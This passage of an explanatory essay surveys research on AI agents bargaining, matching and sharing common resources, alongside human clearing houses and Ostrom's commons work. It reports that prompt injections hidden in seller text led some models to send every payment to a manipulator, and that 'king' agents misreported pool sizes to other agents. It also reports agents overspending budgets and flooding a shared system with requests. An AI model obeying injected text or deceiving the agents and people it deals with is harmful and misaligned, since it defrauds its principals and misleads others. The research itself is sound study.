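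A difference of about $2.50 is large relative to the median price of $12. Haiku sold one broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The missed deals may have mattered more than the prices. The agents closed 782 deals across the four markets, so the average person took part in about 5.7 per market, and people represented by Haiku missed two. The price estimates are also less certain, because the researchers assigned the models at random but not the deals. Opus may have been better at finding promising trades, in which case the price difference would overstate its skill at haggling.

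The best-known finding is that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 is even-handed, people represented by Haiku rated their deals 4.06 and those represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. But 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. Even if 70% of people truly preferred what Opus got them, a test of this size would miss it about half the time. These participants did, however, see the results of all four markets before answering, while customers in a real market would not see what a better agent would have achieved.

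Instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

The participants were volunteers from one company who traded small items with each other, in a market that Anthropic did not make especially competitive. Nobody tried to cheat. The people Haiku represented probably still gained from taking part, since they had set their own limits, so the experiment shows unequal gains more than losses. Better bargaining also doesn't guarantee a sensible purchase, as when one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

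### When the better agent wins

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had found a similar gap in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. They first had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with a copy of itself, then replaced one side with a weaker model. As buyers, the weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had, and as sellers they received 7% to 14% less. These averages come from sales worth more than $1.2 million each, so they mostly reflect real estate.

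Some agents also went over the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest models, did so in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. A large budget could be a disadvantage, because agents that had one bargained less. Some told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price.

Even a gap of 1% or 2% could add up if, as Tomašev and colleagues expect, agents negotiate far more often than people can.

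*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) complicates the idea that the stronger model wins. It reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer and seller negotiated the quantity and total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. Among models from the same developer, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 took 65% of the surplus when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it.

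Among models from different developers, general ability was a poor predictor of how well a model bargained. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the surplus when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

Giving both sides the same model did not produce equal shares either. The buyer got 91% of the surplus when both sides used Qwen3-Max and 38% when both used GPT-5.2. This is a problem for one remedy described in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), giving agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Another remedy it describes, a basic agent service for everyone, would at least protect people from the worst agents. The paper also argues that unequal agents may still be an improvement if they weaken online platforms' power over their users.

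A basic service would help most where weak agents lose money. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse unprofitable contracts, but one side still accepted one in 19.2% of negotiations between models of the weakest tier, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Nearly all of these mistakes came from two older models that do not reason before answering. A simple program that checks the profit before an agent signs could prevent them.

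The strongest influence on the split was patience, which the researchers set by telling both agents in the prompt how much delay would hurt each side. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer could wait and 26% when the seller could. Across negotiations between identical models, patience explained 90% of the variation that the design accounted for, although that is only about 14% of all the variation. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions hardly mattered. Telling an agent that it can wait changes which offers it can refuse, but telling it to be tough may change only its tone.

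*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did not reliably get better deals when they were given their partner's preferences. The agents understood the preferences, but they often conceded more for less in return.

Customers as a group may gain even if their agents are unequal. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) covers markets where sellers know better than customers what the customers need, as with car repairs. Competition between agents pushed prices toward a range of 2.7 to 4.7, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people. Only sellers' agents averse to unequal outcomes charged as much as the human sellers had. Customers were better off in almost every condition, but a much larger share of the trade went to a single seller.

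### The first offer usually wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation developed mainly at Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose among many sellers, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The customer values the order at twice its average price if it meets every request, and at nothing otherwise.

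When the search returned the three best matches, agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary text search, most of the commercial models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without asking about the seating.

Agents made worse choices when they saw longer lists of search results. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

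Every model also strongly favored the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. The third offer was often never chosen. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 it was as low as 4.5 times in one setting. When several offers are equally good, taking the first leaves the customer no worse off. But the researchers suspect that this bias contributes to the losses from longer lists, where offers differ. It is also unfair to businesses, since a restaurant with better food may sell almost nothing if its computer responds more slowly.

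Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning elsewhere, or text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. The disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but sometimes followed the most forceful instructions. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates are out of date, but a customer's exposure to fraud will probably still depend on which model they use.

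### How a clearing house assigns places

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that existing protocols let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but none determines who gets a resource that many agents want. A central clearing house allocates such resources without bargaining. Everyone submits a ranking of their options, and an algorithm assigns the places.

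The best-known algorithm is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose three students apply to three schools with one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's ranking | North | West | South |
| Ben's ranking | South | West | North |
| Cleo's ranking | North | South | West |
| North's ranking | Ben | Ada | Cleo |
| South's ranking | Cleo | Ben | Ada |
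| West's ranking | Ada | Ben | Cleo |

1. Ada and Cleo apply to North, and Ben applies to South. North provisionally keeps Ada and rejects Cleo. South provisionally keeps Ben.
2. Cleo applies to South, which prefers her to Ben and rejects him.
3. Ben applies to West, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a school, so the places become final.

The result is stable, which means that no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Cleo would prefer North, but North prefers Ada. Ben would prefer South, but South prefers Cleo. The result is stable for any number of students, because a student who prefers another school must already have applied there and been rejected for someone the school ranks higher. The school can only have replaced that person later with someone it ranks higher still.

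The result depends on which side makes the offers. If the schools do, North chooses Ben, South chooses Cleo and West chooses Ada, and the algorithm stops after one round. This matching is also stable, but Ada gets her second choice instead of her first, and Ben gets his third instead of his second.

### Why some British schemes collapsed

Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, used the history of British medical training to test whether stability matters in practice. Until the mid-1960s, new doctors arranged their hospital posts privately with consultants, the senior doctors in charge. To beat the competition, consultants promised posts earlier and earlier, sometimes years before graduation. Students accepted, then broke their promises when something better came up. Many regions then set up clearing houses, and Roth obtained the details of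 seven.

| Scheme | How it matched people | Stable? | Still in use in 1991? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (from 1969), Cardiff | Deferred acceptance | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| Newcastle, Birmingham, Edinburgh (from 1967) | Best combination of the two rankings first | Often not | No |
| London Hospital, Cambridge | Highest total score | Often not | Yes |

Newcastle's scheme multiplied the rank each student gave a consultant by the rank the consultant gave the student, and filled the posts with the lowest products first. Suppose a consultant's three favorite students have already made private deals. The fourth choice is available but ranks this consultant fourth, which gives a product of 16. The consultant's fifteenth choice, who ranks the consultant first, has a product of 15 and gets the post. The consultant and the fourth choice could have avoided this by agreeing in advance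 to rank each other first, because pairs who did so were always matched. Private deals spread, and participants who followed the rules often went unmatched. Shortly before the scheme ended, up to 80% of participants used the computer only to confirm a first choice.

Seven schemes are a small sample, and Cardiff copied its method from Edinburgh. The London and Cambridge schemes survived without being stable, but they were small, and their organizers thought it bad form to refuse a post. Roth strengthens the case by explaining step by step why private deals returned. Kagel and Roth, in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, also reproduced the pattern in a laboratory, at least when participants lost more from a bad match than from an early one.

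Central control alone therefore did not make a market robust. The schemes lasted where people had little to gain by bypassing them, or where bypassing them was socially awkward. The American clearing house for new doctors was voluntary, and about 95% of graduates took part from 1952 until the mid-1970s. Participation then fell as more married couples looked for two jobs in the same area, a case the algorithm handled badly.

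Consultants in Birmingham tended to promise their posts to the first acceptable student who approached them, much as the shopping agents accepted the first acceptable offer. A clearing house removes the advantage of being first, because it considers all the rankings together. But agents can arrange side deals much faster than doctors could, so an unstable scheme for agents would probably collapse sooner.

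### Honest and strategic families

Boston's public schools used a rule with the same weakness from 1999 to 2005. The district assigned as many children as possible to their first choices before considering second choices. In the example, Ada gets North and Ben gets South in the first round. Cleo is rejected by North and can't get into South because it is already full, although South ranks her highest.

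| Rule | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, students apply | North (1st choice) | West (2nd) | South (2nd) |
| Deferred acceptance, schools make offers | West (2nd) | North (3rd) | South (2nd) |
| Old Boston rule, all rank honestly | North (1st) | South (1st) | West (3rd) |
| Old Boston rule, Cleo puts South first | North (1st) | West (2nd) | South (2nd) |

Cleo's parents can get her into South by pretending it is her first choice, but only if they know how the system works. Some Boston parents knew. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) quotes a parents' group that taught such tactics, and the district's own guide recommended considering less popular schools. Other families lacked this knowledge. Nearly 20% listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27% of their children got none of the schools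 on their lists.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, proved that under Boston's old rule, honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school they do not rank first. Strategic families do at least as well under that rule as under deferred acceptance, provided they coordinate on the outcome that suits them best. When students do the proposing in deferred acceptance, no family can gain by misstating its ranking. Trying for a first choice does not hurt a family's chances at its second, because the second school has not yet made its assignments final. Boston switched to deferred acceptance in July 2005, over the objections of the leader of the parents' group.

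Some honest families do worse after the change. Ben ranks the schools honestly and does better under the old rule, at Cleo's expense. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, showed that many honest students can do better under the old rule when large groups have equal priority, as in Boston, where a lottery broke the ties. Deferred acceptance prevents families from losing out through poor tactics, but it doesn't guarantee them a better school.

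Haiku's owners lacked that protection. If both models had submitted the same honest ranking to such a clearing house, the stronger one could not have won its owner a better place. A better agent could still help by finding out what its owner wants and what he already has.

### What a ranking leaves out

Central matching works for schools and hospital posts because everyone can rank the same kind of thing. A new American doctor's salary was part of the job description, so nobody needed to negotiate it. In Project Deal, whether a bike was worth buying depended on its price, its condition and what else the buyer had found. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an option no form would have listed. A clearing house for such a market would have to allow prices and combinations, and even one common combination can cause trouble, as married couples did in the American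 system.

Someone must also decide whose claims come first. If South gave Ben priority over Cleo because his sister went there, he would get his first choice and Cleo her last, even though the algorithm and the students' honest rankings were unchanged. In Boston, the district gave priority to siblings, and to children living nearby for half the places. In the British schemes, the consultants set the priorities by ranking the students. Edinburgh's stable and lasting scheme let surgeons specify that they would employ no more than one woman at a time, and the algorithm applied this rule.

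## Shared resources with and without a central allocator

The clearing houses for schools and hospitals divided up a fixed number of places. Fish, groundwater and the capacity of a computer network are harder to divide, because what people take today affects how much will be there tomorrow. Economists call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the rest.

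### A lake with five users

Suppose five people fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double by the next month, up to that limit. If the lake starts full and each person catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again a month later, so the five can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely.

If one of them takes 20 tons, only 40 remain, and the lake starts the next month with 80. To refill it, the group has to leave 50 tons again, so it can catch only 30, or 6 tons each.

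| Catch in tons | The greedy user | Each of the other four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Second month, while the lake refills | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Both months | 26 | 16 | 90 |
| Both months if everyone takes 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

Each extra ton caught this month means two tons fewer next month, but the user who catches it bears only a fifth of that loss, or 0.4 tons. A greedy user who catches 10 extra tons therefore comes out 6 tons ahead, while the other four lose 4 tons each and the group as a whole loses 10. A sole owner would bear the entire loss and so would not catch the extra fish. With 64 users, each would bear only about 0.03 tons of the loss per extra ton, so the temptation to overfish grows with the size of the group.

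A user gains by taking more only if the others take less to compensate. If one user takes 20 tons every month and the rest keep taking 10, the lake is empty in the third month. By then the greedy user has caught at most 60 tons, compared with 120 in a year at 10 tons a month. If all five take 20 tons, the lake is empty within a month. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this kind of collapse famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", although the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that real communities often avoid it.

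### Agents left to manage it themselves

The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test LLM agents. Five agents running on the same model choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. A run succeeds if the fish last for 12 months. The paper uses the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a polluted river.

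GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, succeeded in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the others emptied the lake in the first month or soon after, so each agent ended up with about 20 tons instead of a possible 120.

Poor foresight explains much of this. When models chose a catch alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. One sentence added to the agents' memory, warning that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, kept the resource going for four more months on average. That sentence also gave the agents the exact limit, so some of the improvement may come from sparing them the calculation.

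Communication also helped, since agents that could not communicate overused the resource by about 22% more. But the norms that groups agreed on were fragile. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 94 to 72 on a scale where 100 means that every agent catches the same amount.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery test in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model, and found the same gap between large and small models. In mixed groups, DeepSeek-V3, which manages the lake well, influenced the weaker GPT-4o-mini to behave more like it.

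Newer models still have this problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the lake. Each agent needs 7 tons a month and starves once it has used up its savings. The five agents need 35 tons in total, and a full lake can supply 50. Even so, groups got through 12 months without any agent starving in only 52.5% of runs.

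Agents manage a shared resource better when they gain less by taking more of it. In a simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), GPT-5 and four other models sustained a shared pool in every run, and only o4-mini often failed. But these agents also earn a share of whatever stays in the pool. An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 point and immediately loses 0.75, which removes most of the incentive to take more.

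AI agents can overuse a shared resource when it is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a renewable energy reserve to share and told each to keep its own electricity supply going. The agents could not communicate or see how much the others used. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%, all three drained the reserve below the level at which it refills fastest, and their own electricity supply suffered later.

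The agents could have avoided this by using less, for example by cutting their flexible demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a central planner maximizing the group's service over time would sustain the reserve. In their calculations, four separate users, each maximizing only its own service, also sustained it if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. The LLM agents behaved more like users who cared less about the future. The lack of a planner was therefore not enough to ruin the reserve, and more patient agents might have saved it.

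### Laws and punishments

Rehm also let the agents govern themselves. They could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limited catches, moved savings from one agent to another or expelled a member. A law took effect if a majority voted for it. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 months without anyone starving.

| What the lake can supply | No laws | Laws by majority vote |
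|---|---|---|
| Plenty (50 tons for a need of 35) | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough (falls to 32.5 tons) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little (falls to 28 tons) | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, although the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). They had almost no effect when resources were scarce.

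In the poorest lake, a group had to build up savings, lose a member or starve. Agents often proposed expelling someone and then voted the proposal down. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent to be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the ballot said the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis.

In the poorest lake, letting the agents reason for longer raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did giving the group a reserve of 100 tons that it could distribute by law. The outcomes were much less equitable with longer reasoning, where all 11 successful groups had expelled at least one member. With the reserve, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Rehm's measure counts both outcomes as successes because an expelled agent does not count as starving.

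Punishment often increases cooperation among people but has not worked well for LLM agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Letting them pay to punish each other did not increase cooperation for models of any size. They tended to punish the most conspicuous contributor, even at the start of the game, when nobody had a history to punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason do no better. According to Borah's summary, they avoid paying to punish others and contribute less themselves.

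Telling agents to be unselfish does not reliably help either. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), larger models survived longer when told to be altruistic, but smaller models often survived longer when told to be selfish, because the altruistic ones sometimes caught too little and starved.

### 2.4 million requests

The resources AI agents already share are mostly computers and networks. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

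That is about one job for every 20,000 requests, but most of the requests were probably repeated attempts to submit the same jobs. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have handled, so it is unclear how much work the excess requests prevented. When the system is busy, an agent that asks more often slightly improves its own chances but slows everyone down. Agents built on the same model also tend to come up with the same tactic at the same time.

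Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but warns that the forum's success would depend on the model and its instructions. Another obvious remedy is a central scheduler that gives each agent a turn, but Anthropic does not report testing one.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes similar floods outside the laboratory, in which programs gathering training data for language models made so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down.

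Willis and colleagues also studied what happens when users copy the most successful assistants. They had three models write strategies for games about sharing, half for users who put the group first and half for selfish users. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user compared results with others and tended to switch to a more successful type. When the games had many players, selfish strategies took over and everyone did poorly. This is consistent with the lake example, where each user's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows. The agents in these games were anonymous and could not negotiate, so the result applies to large groups without institutions.

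### An AI that divides the pool

An alternative is to put one AI system in charge of handing out the resource. Such a system has two well-known forerunners. The AI Economist, begun at Salesforce in 2020, trained one program to set income taxes in a simulated economy while other programs, acting as workers, learned to respond. The later "Democratic AI" study, from Google DeepMind, trained a program to divide the proceeds of an investment game among people so as to win their votes. The resulting policy combined redistribution with penalties for free riders. The fund in that game had a fixed size, so players could not exhaust it.

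In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) removed that protection. In each round of their game, a manager divides a pool of up to 200 units among four people. Each person keeps some of their share as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40% before it re-enters the pool. If everyone keeps 29%, a full pool stays full. Anyone who keeps more earns more in that round but leaves a smaller pool for the group. The game ends when the pool is empty or after 40 rounds, a limit the players do not know. Players cannot talk, vote or punish each other.

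The researchers first tried simple rules. If the pool contains *R* units, player *i* receives

*w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · (player *i*'s share of everything returned in the last round)

With *w* = 1, all players get the same share, so free riders lose nothing by keeping everything they receive. With *w* = 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned. A player who returns nothing then gets nothing and, with nothing to return, can never rejoin the game. The "mixed" rule sets *w* to 0.5.

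Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games and built neural networks that imitated the human players. They trained the AI manager on these imitations, where it learned by trial and error which offers led to the highest total earnings. They then tested the manager and the three simple rules on new people, with 40 groups of four for each. In the table, a Gini coefficient of 0 means all four people in a group earned the same, and higher values mean more inequality.

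| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four still taking part | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI manager | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

(Koster and colleagues write that 55% "of these" games kept all four players, which would mean 55% of the 26 games that lasted. That is not a whole number of games, so the figure probably refers to all 40.)

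Total earnings under the AI manager were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The pool did not last significantly longer than under the proportional rule, but many more people were still taking part. Inequality was lowest under the equal and mixed rules, mainly because the pool usually collapsed and nobody earned much.

The AI manager shared almost equally when the pool was full and favored players who returned more when it was low. It cut off players who kept everything, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The proportional rule permanently excluded players who did the same.

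Koster and colleagues turned this behavior into a rule that people can understand, *w* = (*R*/200)²². The rule shares a full pool equally, but the weight on equal sharing falls to 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180, so sharing is nearly proportional unless the pool is almost full. In a second experiment, this rule produced about the same total earnings as the AI manager and divided them more equally.

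The researchers then trained a new AI manager on more data. It earned the players somewhat more than the simple rule did, but again divided the money less equally. The players preferred the simple rule, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand. That preference may be partly due to the instructions, in which the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only that the AI manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

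The AI manager's advantage grew as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, total earnings rose under the new AI manager and fell under the proportional rule.

### What the allocator's advantage depends on

Every rule that Koster and colleagues tested, including equal sharing, is a central allocator. The experiment shows that a good allocator can do much better than a crude one, but not that an allocator does better than people who manage the pool themselves, because no group had the chance to try.

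Rehm's lake allows a more direct comparison, because in one version of the poorest lake a single agent could pass laws without a vote. Groups under this dictator avoided starvation in 15% of runs, compared with 2.5% under majority rule, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Removing the vote meant that every proposed expulsion became law, but it did not make the decisions good, and these groups still did worse than groups that voted but had a reserve or more time to reason.

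The manager in Koster's game also had near-perfect information. It saw the size of the pool and what each person returned, which is more than Hayek thought a planner could count on. The researchers tested the AI manager with false readings of the pool in games with simulated players. When the reading was low, it became harsher and its offers less equal, so an error could make it punish people when the pool is plentiful. The simple rule is even more sensitive to such errors, since mistaking a full pool for one with 180 units would cut the weight on equal sharing from 100% to 10%. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes it as an open question whether a learned allocator can sustain cooperation when people share many small, overlapping pools instead of one.

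The designers also chose the manager's goal, which was total earnings, and the retrained manager accepted more inequality to increase them. A worse goal would have done more damage. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested fishing groups of GPT-4o agents with a permanent leader, who proposed policies but did not allocate the fish. When the leader cared about the group, 90% of groups lasted to the end. No group did when the leader wanted to outdo the others or when there was no leader, and groups with the competitive leader collapsed sooner than those without one.

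Koster's players could not refuse the manager's authority. They could keep what they received but could not take from the pool themselves. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from an ordinary shared resource, and compare the manager's offers to fishing quotas. Real quotas also need inspectors, because someone with a small quota can exceed it by fishing at night. The experiment does not test what happens when people can bypass the manager, but doctors and hospitals bypassed several of the British clearing houses when private deals suited them better.

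Finally, the manager kept nothing for itself. Borah's simulations suggest what can happen when the most powerful agent also wants a share. In the versions with a "king", one of four agents chose last and could take everything that was left. The table gives averages for the six models that Borah reports in most detail. Equality is 1 when all four agents earn the same.

| Powers | Runs in which the pool lasted | Equality |
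|---|---|---|
| All four equal | 90% | 0.99 |
| A king who can take everything left | 23% | 0.89 |
| A king who also announces the size of the pool | 13% | 0.79 |

Kings who announced the size of the pool gave a false figure in 94% of rounds, usually too low, which encouraged the others to take less. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o kings who could not lie preserved the pool in every run, while GPT-5 kings never did. These kings were users with extra powers rather than neutral managers, so the results apply most directly to an allocator whose owner also draws on the pool.

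## Agents that choose their own leaders

Koster's players could not leave their manager, nor could Borah's agents leave their king. A leader has a reason to treat followers well if they can leave. Polycentric governance has more than one center of authority, so followers can leave one for another.

### Too many governments

The idea grew out of a dispute over American cities. Reformers complained that a typical metropolitan area was a "crazy-quilt pattern" of cities, counties and special districts, and wanted to merge these into one large government. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that many independent centers can function as a system if they take one another into account. The centers can compete, sign contracts, cooperate, or ask a central body to settle a conflict. The researchers considered it an empirical question whether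 centers actually do so. They thought that different services need units of different sizes, and they accepted that competition between governments can do harm and may call for some central decision-making.

Elinor Ostrom, who was married to the first author, Vincent Ostrom, later tested the idea by studying police departments. In several American cities, she and her colleagues found no case in which a large centralized department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighborhoods. Across 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated each other's work. But the best size depended on the job, since areas were more efficient when only a few organizations ran radio communications and crime laboratories.

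Her fieldwork on shared resources also bears on equity. A comparison of irrigation systems in Nepal, later expanded to 229, found that farmer-run systems produced more rice, stayed in better repair and shared water more equally than government-run ones. One measure was how much water reached farmers at the far end of the canals, who go short when those upstream take too much. The researchers adjusted for differences in the environment, but farmers may have organized themselves mainly in places where they already got along. A study of 163 forests found no difference in density between the 76 that governments had designated as protected and the 87 under other arrangements.

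### Which communities keep their commons

Elinor Ostrom first looked for particular rules that lasting communities share. Communities had 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how much they may take, when and where, but no single rule explained success. In 1990, she instead proposed eight broader "design principles". *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) split three of the principles in two and tested them all on 77 published cases. The totals in the table vary because few case studies covered every principle.

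| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to their contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Somebody monitors use and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
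| Users can settle disputes cheaply and locally | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Penalties start small and increase | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| The state lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several layers of organization nest inside one another | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

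The last principle is the closest to polycentric governance, and it has the weakest support (p = 0.065). Having many centers distinguished successes from failures less well than having monitors who answer to the users. Cox and colleagues describe two guarded forests in Nepal. In one, the villagers paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to take too much timber.

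These correlations can be misleading. A study of 95 Indian communities found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest has deteriorated. Randomized trials avoid this problem. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* summarizes trials in six countries, in which community monitoring reduced the use of shared resources and made users more satisfied with them. These trials support only community monitoring, the one principle they tested.

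The other principles may not work individually. *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) reexamined 69 of the cases and counted a case as a success only if the resource was healthy and its users were free of serious conflict. Successful communities had 8.7 of the 11 principles on average, and failed ones had 4.3. Which principles mattered depended partly on the resource. Clear membership was important for fish that travel long distances, such as tuna, while monitoring was more important for forests. But only 27 of the cases had complete information, so the evidence for any particular combination is weak.

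Research on polycentric governance itself is less encouraging. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and found both good and bad outcomes, with little to explain the difference. Most of the studies covered two years or less, which is too short to show whether a system adapts to shocks. Such adaptation is one of the main reasons people give for wanting many centers. Local control may also need support from above. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) concludes that community fisheries are less robust without links to higher levels of government.

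### Why a large group tempts its leader

Theorists often make easy entry and exit a condition of polycentric governance. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models mathematically when the threat of leaving restrains a leader, then tests the model's rules on LLM agents.

In the model, an agent that works alone pays a fixed cost *k* in every round, for something like an administrative system. A group of *m* agents, including its leader, pays the same *k* in total, so each pays *k*/*m*. Everyone except the leader also loses *l* per round from giving up control over its own decisions. Joining an honest leader is worthwhile if *k*/*m* + *l* is no more than *k*, which means that the group must have at least

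*m* = *k* / (*k* − *l*)

members. Larger groups are always cheaper for their members.

The leader can exploit a member by taking *d* from it in each round. Members cannot leave until the end of a term, which lasts a set number of rounds. An exploited member then leaves with probability *a*, which combines the chance that it notices the exploitation with the chance that it acts. In the model, no new member replaces one that leaves.

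When an agent leaves a group of *m*, fewer agents share the fixed cost *k*, so the leader's own share rises from *k*/*m* to *k*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *k* / (*m*(*m* − 1)). In a group of 3, that increase is *k*/6 per round. In a group of 30, it is only *k*/870. As a group grows, each member bears a smaller share of the fixed cost, but the leader also loses less when any one member leaves.

Let *δ* be the chance that the interaction continues after each round, and let *D* be *δ* raised to the number of locked-in rounds. Exploiting one member for a whole term is worth *d*(1 − *D*)/(1 − *δ*) to the leader. The expected later loss is *a* · *D* · *k* / (*m*(*m* − 1)), divided by the same 1 − *δ*. The leader does better by behaving if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which means that

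*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *a* *k* *D* / (*d*(1 − *D*))

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set *k* = 1, *l* = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, *δ* = 0.99 and *a* = 1, with terms of five rounds. The minimum size is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a group needs at least three agents. *D* is 0.951, and the right-hand side of the condition is 48.5, so groups of up to seven agents satisfy it (7 · 6 = 42) but groups of eight do not (8 · 7 = 56). The table shows the results for members and leaders. An agent on its own loses 1 per round.

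| Group size | Cost per round to a member that is not exploited | Leader's gain from exploiting one member for a term | Leader's later loss if that member leaves for good |
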